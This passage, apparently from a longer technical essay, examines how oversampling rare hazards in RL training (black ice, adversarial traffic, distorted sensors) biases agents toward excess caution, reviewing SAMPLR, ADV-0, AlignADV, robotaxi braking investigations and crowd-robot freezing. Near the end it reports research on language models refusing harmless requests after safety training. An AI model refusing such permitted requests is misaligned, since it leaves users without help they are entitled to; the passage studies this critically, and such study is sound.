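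The uncorrected curriculum failed because it kept changing how often each fruit was right. When an agent always eats the banana, its regret is highest on apple levels, so the curriculum supplies more of them until the agent switches to the apple, and then it supplies more banana levels. If this cycle settled, the apple would be right ten times in thirteen whatever the true odds, since that is the rate at which the two fruits are worth the same on average. The agent would eat the apple three times in thirteen and earn about 2.8 instead of 3.0. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, in which an agent trained on a refined regret objective behaves like a careful reasoner whose starting odds come from that objective and not from the world.

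The curriculum never settled in the experiment. The damage was greatest when the true share was 70 per cent. It was smaller in further tests at 50 and 30 per cent, where the curriculum had to shift the odds further to reverse the best choice.

### Driving on black ice

The second experiment is much closer to the icy bend. A simulated racing car drives from camera images that do not show ice, and on an icy stretch it can neither accelerate nor brake. Completing a track earns 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for every time step. Each track has its own frequency of ice, drawn from a distribution in which most tracks have little and the average is one stretch in sixteen.

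Because the frequency of ice varies between tracks, the stretches the car has already covered are evidence about the rest. SAMPLR's second simulator counts the icy and clear stretches so far and updates the odds of ice. After ten stretches without ice, it puts ice on about 4 per cent of the remaining track. If five of the ten were icy, it puts ice on about 23 per cent.

Each agent trained for 5 million steps, again with ten runs per method. Jiang and colleagues then tested the agents on models of Formula 1 circuits, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. These are the average returns:

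| Frequency of ice in the test | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the true frequencies, SAMPLR and naive grounding scored within 2 points of each other, with a standard error of 6 on each figure, so the extra ice in SAMPLR's training levels did not measurably hurt its performance in ordinary conditions. At 40 per cent ice, SAMPLR scored more than twice as much as any other method, and its lead at 40 and 60 per cent was very unlikely to be due to chance. Since naive grounding gave the agent the same odds but not the extra ice, SAMPLR's lead over it is good evidence that practice on the hazard improved the agent's skill. That skill was still limited,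 at 195 points out of a possible 1,000.

The uncorrected curriculum had the lowest score in every row. Too much ice in training does not explain this, because its agent drove over less ice on average than the agent trained by random sampling. The curriculum selected tracks for high regret rather than for danger, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it favoured clear tracks because their higher returns allow more regret. It scored 38 points below random sampling at the true frequencies, which is only slightly more than the combined standard error of about 31, so the difference could be chance.

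The experiment therefore included no agents trained in the usual way, where a trainer deliberately raises a hazard's frequency and leaves it there, and none that used likelihood ratios. The results support grounding over random sampling and over a regret-seeking curriculum. They don't show how much an agent loses through excess caution when a trainer puts ice on every tenth stretch, or whether likelihood-ratio weights would have done as well as redrawing.

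The proof assumes that the agent can act on its whole history, but the network that Jiang and colleagues describe for the driving test takes in one image at a time and has no memory, unlike the one in the fruit game. It can't remember sliding earlier and slow down for the rest of an icy track, so it has to learn one compromise for all the tracks that look alike. Under random sampling, the odds in that compromise would average out at the true 6 per cent. SAMPLR's curriculum favours icy tracks, where the updated odds are higher, so the average would be above 6 per cent and the agent should end up slightly too cautious. The score of 616 suggests that the effect was small here, but it could be larger with a hazard as rare as ice on the bend, or with a curriculum that favoured the hazard more strongly.

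### What grounding requires

SAMPLR requires a trainer that can reset the simulator to any exact state, knows the true distribution of the hidden factor, and can sample that factor given what the agent has observed so far. The driving test met all three requirements perfectly. The second simulator was an exact copy of the first, and the updated odds of ice could be calculated exactly. Jiang and colleagues suggest substitutes for cases where this is impossible, including a learned model of the environment, a network trained to predict the hidden factor, and an estimate of the true distribution that improves during training. They did not test any of these, so it is unclear how much of the benefit remains when the second simulator is inaccurate.

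The method is also slower. A driving run took about 42 hours with SAMPLR and 24 hours with each of the others.

Like corrected training, SAMPLR is only as good as the trainer's estimate of the true frequency, which advocates of robust training distrust. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a system that would inherit the bias in its estimates of who its users are. The driving test suggests a partial answer, because the trainer specified a range of possible frequencies instead of a single number. An agent with memory could use that range to start out with ordinary caution and slow down once it met more ice than usual.

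Grounding does not fix weaknesses in the curriculum itself. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Prioritized Level Replay on simulated physics puzzles for 2 billion steps, 400 times as long as the driving agents. The curriculum beat random sampling. But on the most complex puzzles, the agents' networks deteriorated during training, and the curriculum kept choosing levels the agents could no longer learn from. Limiting the size of the network's parameters and changing how it predicted values gave much better results without changing the curriculum. The tests did not involve hidden factors, but a long run of SAMPLR would probably need similar fixes.

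### Cheaper substitutes

A trainer who doesn't know the true odds can still work out which factors are safe to alter. Li and colleagues' method needs only a diagram of what influences what. For each decision, it checks whether altering a factor could affect later rewards in a way that the agent's observations don't account for. If so, the curriculum must not alter that factor.

Li and colleagues tried this on a puzzle game in which the agent pushes a box to a goal. A hidden factor decides at each moment whether the push earns 10 or loses 10, and the box's colour shows which, with yellow meaning a gain. If a trainer paints the box yellow all the time to make the game easier, the hidden factor is still unfavourable three times in four, so pushing the yellow box loses 5 on average and the agent learns never to push. Four established curriculum methods, including Prioritized Level Replay, failed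 for this reason. When they barred the methods from changing the colour, all four succeeded and beat an agent trained directly on the original game.

A trainer could easily make the same mistake on the icy bend. To get more frosty scenes, they might add frost to the verge without adding ice to the road, and the car would learn to ignore frost. The trainer should change how often ice occurs and let the frost follow from it. Li and colleagues' test would detect the error, but like naive grounding it preserves the true odds by leaving hidden factors unchanged, so it provides no extra practice on hidden ice.

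*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a looser safeguard, which reserves 20 per cent of every training batch for the environment where the agent will be used. The agent still practises its real task, but this does little to keep the true odds when they are hidden. If the probability of ice were 0.001 on a fifth of the trips and 0.1 on the rest, its overall frequency would be 0.08, forty times the break-even point of 0.002. To bring it below that point, the trainer would have to reserve about 99 per cent of the trips, which would remove almost all the extra practice.

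Some recent work uses "grounded" in a different sense. *ADEPT* (2025) generates training environments for robots with a model that has learned what realistic environments look like, and the robot's performance guides which ones it generates. This keeps each environment plausible but doesn't preserve how often each kind occurs in reality, so realistic patches of ice could still appear a hundred times too often.

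## How agents trained without correction behave in tests

In the icy bend example, an agent trained on oversampled ice without correction gets less reward on ordinary roads than it should. In most driving experiments, though, agents that practised in deliberately dangerous traffic crashed less often and got further along their routes than agents trained on ordinary recordings, even when tested in ordinary recorded traffic. These gains are probably real, but an agent that makes them can still be too cautious.

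### Practising against hostile traffic

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, trains a simulated car on 400 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In each scene, it turns one other vehicle into an adversary and chooses that vehicle's path in three steps:

1. A traffic-prediction model proposes 32 paths the vehicle could plausibly take.
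2. A quick geometric calculation estimates how much reward the agent would earn against each path, based on the agent's five most recent drives through the scene.
3. The program draws one path at random, with the odds tilted towards paths that leave the agent with little reward. A temperature controls the strength of the tilt.

ADV-0 also periodically retrains the prediction model to propose paths that hurt the current agent more, with a penalty for departing from ordinary traffic. Every training episode contains an attack, and no weights correct for how rarely real drivers behave this way.

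The researchers trained agents with six learning algorithms: PPO, SAC, TD3, GRPO, and versions of PPO and SAC designed to limit safety violations. They ran each one five times and tested the agents on 100 new scenes. The table gives averages over the six algorithms. CAT is an older method whose adversary aims only for collisions. The last column shows results under an attack that none of the agents had trained against.

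| Training | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 69.2% | 33.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 68.2% | 31.2% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 26.3% |

ADV-0 lowered the crash rate on ordinary traffic for all six algorithms, by between 0.3 percentage points (GRPO) and 8.7 (SAC). It also helped in real dangerous situations, which the researchers found by searching 500 further recordings for near-collisions, hard braking and unusual manoeuvres. In those scenes, when the other vehicles could react, agents trained on recorded traffic had near misses 90 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for ADV-0's agents. ADV-0's agents also drove more smoothly.

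How well the agents learned depended on the strength of the attacks, which the temperature controls. With a temperature near zero, the adversary always took the worst path and the agents learned less well, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early on. At 5, the attacks were too mild to expose the agents' weaknesses. The researchers chose 0.1, which is still severe, because it trained the best drivers. A crash lowers the agent's score by 10 points. If the scores enter the formula unscaled, then at a temperature of 5 a path that causes a crash is e², or about seven, times as likely as an otherwise equal path that doesn't, and at 0.1 it is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The value 0.1 therefore doesn't give a sensible estimate of how bad a crash is.

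### Why ordinary scores can rise

Even the best of these agents crashed in about one ordinary scene in six, or roughly once per minute of driving. Agents that drive this poorly can improve a lot with practice, and that improvement can hide the harm done by training on the wrong hazard probabilities.

Suppose that, besides the icy bend, the car meets a vehicle that cuts in front of it on one trip in a hundred. The car can see this happening, and a crash reduces its reward by 500. A car trained at the true frequencies has had little practice and crashes in 80 per cent of cut-ins, while a car trained on oversampled hazards crashes in 40 per cent. The extra skill adds 0.01 × 0.4 × 500 = 2 to the second car's average reward per trip. That car is too cautious on the bend, where it gets 8 instead of 9, but its total reward on ordinary roads is still higher by 1 per trip.

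If the first car trains for longer and gets its crash rate in cut-ins down to 50 per cent, the second car's extra skill is worth only 0.5 per trip. Its caution still loses it 1 per trip, as before, so it falls 0.5 behind. A comparison with an agent trained on recorded traffic can't isolate that loss, because the two agents differ in both skill and odds. The trainer would have to compare the second car with one that had the same practice and the right odds.

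Some of ADV-0's gain may come from more varied training scenes rather than more dangerous ones. An agent that trains on 400 fixed recordings can overfit to them, and the adversary adds variety by repeatedly changing one vehicle's path. In the ADV-0 experiments, retraining the adversary narrowed the gap between the agents' scores on training scenes and on new ones.

The adversary's goal matters too. ADV-0's adversary tries to lower the agent's total reward, which includes progress along the route, so it can succeed by making the car stall. In one test, its attacks caused failures other than crashes in 21 per cent of scenes, compared with 8 per cent for attacks aimed only at collisions. An agent trained against this adversary therefore has a reason not to freeze at the first sign of trouble, unlike one trained only against attacks that aim for collisions.

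### Hazards that no driver could escape

*From Attacks to Curricula* introduces AlignADV, a method for dealing with attacks the agent cannot survive whatever it does. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing actions, so if braking, steering and accelerating all end in the same crash, the agent learns only to avoid the situations that led to it. If the adversary can cause such a crash anywhere, the agent can avoid those situations only by not driving.

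A small change to the bend example shows how quickly this can happen. The car can now also stay parked, which earns 0. On some trips, an attacker hits the car if it is moving at any speed, and the crash earns the usual −990. Driving slowly earns 8 on the other trips, so its average reward is 8 − 998*u*, where *u* is the share of trips with an attack. Parking is better once *u* exceeds 0.8 per cent, or one trip in 125. If such crashes almost never happen on real roads, correcting for their true frequency would remove the problem.

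AlignADV removes nearly all the unavoidable crashes instead. It uses a rule-based expert driver that knows in advance what every other vehicle will do, and has it drive through each attack. If the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 per cent of the route, the attack counts as solvable. AlignADV then trains the attack generator to favour solvable attacks, which cut the unsolvable share from 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with the vehicles coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

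The full method also predicts how likely the current agent is to succeed in each scene and samples scenes in proportion to the agent's chance of failing. From halfway through training, at least nine in ten episodes contain a new attack. The researchers used one learning algorithm, TD3, and tested on 98 scenes.

| Training | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crash rate under attack |
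|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% |
| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% |
| Full method | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% |

The full method is clearly better than training on recorded traffic. The evidence that unavoidable crashes harm training is much weaker. Removing them lowered the crash rate on ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points, or about one scene out of 98, which is less than the variation between training runs. The agents trained on unconstrained attacks didn't become passive, since they completed more of their routes than agents trained on recorded traffic.

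The rewards may explain why. In ADV-0's experiments, the car earns about two points per metre and loses 10 for a crash, so a car that drives ten metres and crashes scores higher than one that never moves. AlignADV uses the same simulator and its agents earn similar totals, so its penalty is probably similar. Under these rewards, a car has little reason to park, however often the adversary hits it. Passivity is a greater risk when the crash penalty is about a hundred times what a normal trip earns, as it is on the bend and arguably should be on a real road.

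The solvability test also doesn't check whether hazards are as rare in training as in reality. The expert knows about hidden ice in advance, so it would slow down every time, and every icy trip would count as solvable. A trainer could put ice on every tenth trip, pass the test, and still produce a car that never drives fast.

### Regret and limits on the attacker

An older remedy trains the adversary to maximize the agent's regret instead of its loss. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the adversary for the gap between their scores. If a crash is unavoidable, both agents crash, the gap is zero and the adversary gets no reward. The adversary therefore learns to create situations that one agent can handle and the other cannot yet.

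Training on regret keeps the agent from becoming passive, but it doesn't restore the true odds. On the bend, a car that drives fast onto ice gets 998 less reward than it could have, and a car that drives slowly on a clear road gets 2 less. An agent trained to minimize its largest regret therefore drives fast on only one trip in 500, which is almost as cautious as an agent trained with ice on every tenth trip. It would drive the same way whether ice occurred on one trip in a hundred or one in a million.

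Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much damage the adversary can do. They compare the most reward an agent could earn after a given action with no attack and under the strongest attack allowed. The adversary must leave at least a fraction α of the difference within the agent's reach. If an agent could earn 100 with no attack and 0 under the strongest one, then with α at 0.6 it must still be able to earn 60. The limit applies separately to each situation, so the adversary can attack strongly in open ground but must attack more weakly on a narrow bridge the agent must cross.

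In a small grid world, ordinary worst-case planning was so pessimistic that the agent avoided the path to its goal. With α at 0.3, it reached the goal and still took some account of the attacks. The main experiment used a simulated running robot whose sensor readings the adversary could distort. Robots trained at a fixed attack strength coped well with that strength and badly with others. A robot trained with α at 0.6 did better than those trained at randomly varied strengths, both without an attack and at every strength tested. The experiment used only three training runs per setting and did not include attacks on the robot's surroundings, so it is still unknown whether the method helps with hazards such as ice.

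On the bend, this limit partly corrects the odds. Suppose the strongest attack raises the frequency of ice to 0.1, which lowers the value of driving fast from 9 to −90. With α at 0.6, the adversary can cause only 0.4 of that drop, so driving fast is worth about −31, as if ice had a frequency of 0.04. The car still slows down, and would speed up only if α were above 0.99. An α that keeps a task achievable can therefore be far too low to match the agent's caution to the true odds.

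### Where ordinary performance fell

The clearest measured drawback comes from distorted sensor readings, which resemble hidden hazards because the robot can't tell whether a reading is accurate. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots against an adversary that altered their readings within a fixed limit, and compared them with robots trained normally using the same underlying algorithm. The worst score is the lowest across all the attacks the researchers tried.

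| Robot | Normal training, no attack | Robust training, no attack | Normal training, worst score | Robust training, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 10,985 | 6,027 | −51 | 4,647 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,199 | 3,297 | 2,979 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5,866 | 5,901 | 337 | 3,442 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,583 | 6,332 | −1,953 | 1,487 |

On HalfCheetah, robust training reduced the score without attacks by 45 per cent. The normally trained robot earns more on average unless the worst attack occurs in more than about 51 per cent of episodes. The robust robot trained entirely on distorted readings, so its attack frequency in training was 100 per cent. The other robust robots built on the same algorithm also lost between a third and almost half of the normal score.

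On the other three robots, robust training reduced performance little or not at all, and on Walker2d and Ant it greatly improved the worst score. So a hidden hazard doesn't always force a tradeoff. The car on the bend has to choose between a fast approach and a safe one. Apparently, HalfCheetah faces a similar choice because its fastest way of running depends on accurate readings, while the other robots' best gaits were already close to safe ones. Nakanishi and colleagues did see excess pessimism on Ant, where training one version of their method entirely on attacked readings ruined its performance. They found that an even mix of attacked and clean readings generally worked well.

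In driving, the worst case was PPO trained on hand-written attacks, in which another vehicle steers to intercept the agent. In ordinary traffic, these agents completed 60.8 per cent of their routes, compared with 69.7 per cent for PPO trained on recordings, and earned 16 per cent less reward. They crashed slightly less often (21.0 against 22.9 per cent) but had more safety violations, which also include leaving the road (0.66 against 0.60 per scene). They probably swerved off the road more often, so they seem to have learned bad habits from the attacks rather than excess caution.

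AlignADV includes a similar case, a comparison group that trained on solvable attacks but sampled scenes by a fixed measure of complexity and risk. This is the closest any of these driving tests came to a fixed training frequency. The group's crash rate on ordinary traffic was almost the same as with random sampling (14.7 against 14.8 per cent), but it completed 74.5 per cent of its routes instead of 77.8. Unnecessary caution could explain this small drop, though the runs varied by a couple of points.

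ADV-0 reports that retraining two existing planners with its method reduced crashes but made driving less efficient. The planners, PlanTF and SMART, are programs that choose a path for a car to follow, and they had learned by imitating human drivers. Retraining cut PlanTF's crash rate on ordinary traffic from 22.0 to 19.9 per cent and SMART's from 25.5 to 23.0 per cent. It also increased the penalty for deviating from a target speed of 10 metres per second by 19 per cent for PlanTF and 8 per cent for SMART. The researchers attribute this increase to more conservative speeds.

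Excess caution doesn't fit well with another result. PlanTF's planned progress over two seconds rose from 14.2 to 16.5, or from about 7 to 8 metres per second if the unit is metres, so on average it planned to drive faster and closer to the target. It may have slowed down near danger and sped up elsewhere, as a good driver would. The change in the speed penalty was also smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of excess caution.

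### What the ordinary tests leave out

In these tests, "ordinary" traffic means recordings with no attack added. ADV-0 uses scenes chosen for their complex interactions between vehicles, so dangerous moments are more common in them than on real roads, which favours cautious agents. On the bend, a car that always drives slowly would score 8 and a fast one 0 in a test where ice appeared on one trip in a hundred. At the true frequency, the slow car still scores 8, but the fast one scores 9.

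The test sets are also too small to reliably contain rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in a thousand scenes, a set of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Excess caution does a little harm on each of many uneventful trips, and a set of complex scenes includes few of those.

The recorded vehicles in these tests don't react to the agent, so if it brakes where the human driver did not, the vehicle behind can run into it. An agent that slowed down everywhere would probably have crashed more, so the low crash rates of ADV-0 and AlignADV are some evidence that their agents were not far too cautious.

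Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, used a larger test of 1,000 new scenes. The agents learned from more than 100,000 recorded scenes without driving in a simulator. Guillen-Perez tried several ways of choosing critical moments and trained agents on those moments more often than they occurred in the data. The most successful method used five simple driving models and favoured moments where their actions differed. It cut the collision rate from 16.0 to 5.5 per cent. This agrees with the other driving results, but again the comparison agent had far less practice on critical moments.

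None of these researchers trained a corrected and an uncorrected agent on the same oversampled hazards and then tested both at the true frequency. The black-ice test came closest, but its uncorrected curriculum put less ice on the road than random sampling did. These experiments therefore don't show how much reward, if any, the uncorrected driving agents lost.

Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, considered both approaches and chose a third. Their method runs the first five steps of an episode, predicts whether the agent will fail and usually abandons the episode if it looks easy. To remove the resulting bias, they gradually return to ordinary sampling by the end of training, because they argue that accurate odds matter most when the policy is close to its final form. Simulated walking robots trained this way failed almost half as often in tests as robots trained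 normally for the same number of steps, and earned more reward. In a footnote, they mention likelihood-ratio weights as an alternative, which they did not test because computing the failure probabilities would be difficult and require a lot of computation.

In the icy bend example, finishing training with hazards at their true frequencies would help only if the trainer also made the car try driving fast again. A car that always drives slowly would keep its old estimate of −90 for driving fast.

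## Which error is safer

The driving experiments do not establish how much reward an over-cautious agent loses. A trainer who is unsure how likely a hazard is can still compare the damage each mistake would do, and the common view is that too much caution does less. On the icy bend, that depends on whether slowing down is safe.

### What each mistake costs

If ice is rarer than the break-even frequency of 0.002, driving slowly is the mistake, and it loses an average of 2 − 1000*p* per trip compared with driving fast. Driving fast is the mistake if ice is more common than that, with an average loss of 1000*p* − 2 per trip.

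| True frequency of ice | Better speed | Cost per trip of choosing the other speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 2 |
| 0.001 | Fast | 1 |
| 0.003 | Slow | 1 |
| 0.01 | Slow | 8 |
| 0.1 | Slow | 98 |

An agent that goes too slowly loses at most 2, which happens when there is never any ice. An agent that goes too fast can lose much more. But going too slowly when the probability of ice is 0.001 loses as much as going too fast when it is 0.003, because both probabilities are equally far from break-even. The case for caution therefore depends on how likely it is that ice is *much* more common than the trainer thinks.

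Suppose the trainer is 90 per cent sure that the frequency is 0.001 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.02. Driving fast is worth 9 at the lower frequency and −10 at the higher one, which averages 7.1. Driving slowly is worth 8, so the car should slow down, even though driving fast is probably the better choice. Using the average frequency, 0.0029, in the usual formula gives the same answer. The unequal losses from the two errors are therefore a reason to average over all the plausible frequencies instead of using the most likely one, but they don't justify any caution beyond that average.

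### When slowing down causes crashes

All of this assumes that a slow car always earns 8. Suppose instead that braking for the bend makes the car behind run into it on 1.5 trips in a thousand, and that this crash also costs 990. Driving slowly is then worth

0.9985 × 8 − 0.0015 × 990 = 6.5.

With ice on 0.001 of trips, the slow car now crashes 1.5 times per thousand trips and the fast car once. Driving slowly is worth 2.5 less per trip than driving fast, instead of 1 less, and the break-even ice frequency rises from 0.002 to 0.0035. A trainer who oversampled ice without correction would not see this. In a simulator with ice on a tenth of the trips and collisions from behind at their natural rate, driving fast is worth −90 and driving slowly 6.5, so the car learns to drive slowly, which leads to more crashes at the true ice frequency.

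Rear-end collisions are often milder than a slide off the road. If one carried a penalty of 200, driving slowly would be worth 7.7 and the break-even frequency would be 0.0023, so the case for caution would be almost as strong. The comparison depends on how often needless braking causes a crash and how bad the crash is.

The best official evidence comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024), which analysed 7,632 cases of hard braking by the software of Cruise, a robotaxi company. It concluded that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. That is about 1.3 crashes per thousand hard stops, close to the 1.5 in the example. The two figures aren't equivalent, because NHTSA counted every hard stop, including the necessary ones, and a car that eases off before a bend surprises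 the driver behind less than one that brakes hard.

NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that got stuck in the road. None of these incidents led to a crash or an injury, although the risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether its hazard lights came on. Sudden braking seems to have been more dangerous than standing still.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its 2025 recall notice that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA (2025) found that Zoox vehicles, of which there were only 258, had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox had updated the software on all the affected vehicles by November 2024, and the agency concluded from Zoox's data that the update had resolved the problem.

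Hard braking can also hurt the people inside. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that TechCrunch found cases of whiplash and sprains among the two companies' test drivers in US workplace-safety data for 2024 and 2025. The contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its cars had driven.

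Evidence from Tesla, by contrast, suggests that unnecessary slowing rarely causes crashes. NHTSA (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 cars whose driver-assistance system sometimes slowed them for no apparent reason, typically by 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds. Drivers had reported about 25,900 incidents, and the agency identified no collisions. If each incident had carried a 1 in 8,600 chance of a crash, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of no crashes. However, Tesla drivers could end the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, as most of those who complained did, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to do this.

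Cautious robotaxis also do not appear to be hit more often than cars driven by people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars with human driving in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. It counts crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Other vehicles hit a Waymo car from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40 per cent lower than for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. Waymo's rate for crashes of all kinds was 68 per cent lower, a larger advantage than for collisions from behind. Extra braking could explain this difference, but so could the fact that a car has little control over the driver behind it.

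A raw count of such collisions is therefore a poor measure of caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light, as any law-abiding driver would have been. Needless braking could have played a part mainly in the 13 collisions with a moving Waymo and the six in which the Waymo was yielding.

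Cruise attributed its cars' behaviour partly to wrong predictions about vehicles following close behind, and Zoox's software sometimes anticipated collisions that were not going to happen. Errors like these can arise in any training scheme, and NHTSA did not trace any of this braking to oversampled training data. But the investigations show that unnecessary caution on a public road injures people, so a trainer can't assume that it only wastes time.

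### Robots that freeze and models that refuse

Robots that move through crowds have long had a problem with caution, which researchers call freezing. The planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to overly conservative predictions about where people will walk. The areas that each person might enter combine to leave the robot nowhere to go.

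Small overestimates of individual risks add up quickly. Suppose 20 people stand near the robot's path and each has a 1 per cent chance of stepping into it, independently of the others. The path is then blocked 18 per cent of the time. If the robot puts each person's chance at 10 per cent, it expects the path to be blocked 88 per cent of the time, and it will expect much the same of every other path.

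More accurate probabilities would only partly solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* reports an argument that even a robot with perfect predictions can freeze if its planner has no model of how people make room for one another. *L2B* (2020) notes that robots trained by reinforcement learning also freeze or take roundabout routes, and it addresses this by letting the robot ask pedestrians to clear a path. A planner that expects people not to move aside overestimates the danger of moving, much as a car does after training on too many icy roads.

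A robot's performance can suffer well before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots stopped completely only at 0.55. It gives a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as an example of a milder form of freezing. The density of training crowds matters too, but few researchers test how much. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report how dense the simulated crowds were or how the robot copes with denser ones.

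In language models, caution takes the form of refusing harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes this as a frequent side effect of training models to refuse harmful ones. Two other papers link it to the contents of the training data.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two sets of harmless examples for mixing with harmful ones in safety training. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 harmless requests. The other was a matched set of 248 harmless requests, which the researchers wrote to contain the same kinds of wording as the harmful examples. Models trained with Alpaca refused many more harmless requests than models trained with the matched set. The matched set also gave a better overall balance between safety and usefulness.

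The Alpaca mix had far more harmless examples but produced the more cautious model, because certain wording appeared almost only in its harmful requests and the model learned to treat that wording as proof of harm. The matched examples corrected the odds of harm *given the wording*, which are the odds the model acts on. The same holds on the bend, where adding thousands of trips on warm, dry roads would not correct a car that had learned to expect ice whenever it saw shade.

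*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found a similar dependence on surface features, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. Kim and Kim split the model responses used in safety training into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety about the same. Both papers tested models that answer requests, not agents that act over many steps, so they are evidence about the mechanism but not about how much reward an agent would lose.

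### When nobody knows the true frequency

Even a trainer who wants to correct for oversampling often has only a trip record from which to estimate the hazard's frequency. As shown earlier, a run of clear trips puts a plausible upper limit on that frequency, called the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. After 1,000 clear trips the bound is 0.003, still above the break-even frequency of 0.002. Bringing it down to 0.002 takes about 1,500 clear trips.

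If ice occurs once in a thousand trips, about 78 per cent of 1,500-trip records will contain at least one icy trip, so the trainer is unlikely to get a clear one. With one icy trip, the trainer needs about 2,400 trips before the bound falls below 0.002. A record that contained ice at exactly its true rate would need about 6,000 trips, six of them icy.

Corrected training relies on the hazard frequency the trainer supplies. Suppose the trainer uses 0.001 and the true frequency is 0.003. The weighted average for driving fast in the simulator will be 9, and more simulated trips will only make the trainer more confident in that figure. On the real road, driving fast is worth 7. The car takes the bend fast, loses 1 per trip compared with driving slowly, and slides three times as often as the trainer expects.

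The frequency may also change. Suppose ice occurs on four trips in a thousand in the three winter months and never otherwise. The yearly average is 0.001, and a car trained on that average drives fast all year and earns 9 per trip. A car that slowed down in winter would earn 8 per trip in those months and 10 in the others, or 9.5 overall. The car can observe the date, so the trainer should supply a separate frequency for each season. A long ice-free record from the summer would not help set the winter frequency, however tight the bound it gave.

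### Training at an upper bound

If a hazard's frequency is unknown, the trainer can correct the training data to the upper bound on that frequency instead of the best estimate. The trainer still chooses *q* to give the agent enough practice, then sets the weights so that the averages match a road with as much ice as is plausible given the record.

With a bound of 0.003 and ice on a tenth of the simulated trips, an icy trip gets the weight 0.003/0.1 = 0.03 and a clear trip 0.997/0.9 = 1.108. The value of driving fast is

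0.1 × 0.03 × (−990) + 0.9 × 1.108 × 10 = 7,

so the car slows down. If a longer record later brings the bound to 0.0015, the trainer changes the weights, the value rises to 8.5 and the car learns to drive fast. The simulator can go on producing ice on every tenth trip throughout.

The 95 per cent bound is more cautious than maximising expected reward requires. Suppose the trainer starts by treating every hazard frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clear trips, the expected frequency is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to 0.002 after 498 trips. A trainer who wanted only to maximise expected reward would let the car drive fast from then on, but the bound keeps it slow for another thousand trips.

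The main argument for the extra margin is that an error in the estimated frequency affects every trip. Over a million trips at a frequency of 0.001, chance alone would rarely move the number of slides far from 1,000. If the real frequency is 0.003, there will be about 3,000 slides, and the extra ones will not average out. Someone responsible for a whole fleet may reasonably accept a somewhat worse expected result to avoid that outcome, as people do when they buy insurance for more than their expected loss.

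For tasks with many steps, Grand-Clément describes the general version of this approach, in which planners look for the policy that does best when every uncertain probability takes its worst value within a set drawn from the data. If the rare event is a windfall, as in the test that Frank and colleagues used, the cautious assumption is the lower bound of its probability, not the upper.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) presents a method that builds a range for each unknown probability, so that all the ranges contain the true values at once with a confidence the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. The reward the policy earns against the worst values in those ranges is then a lower bound, with the same confidence, on what it will earn in the real environment. Corrected training at a single best estimate provides no such bound.

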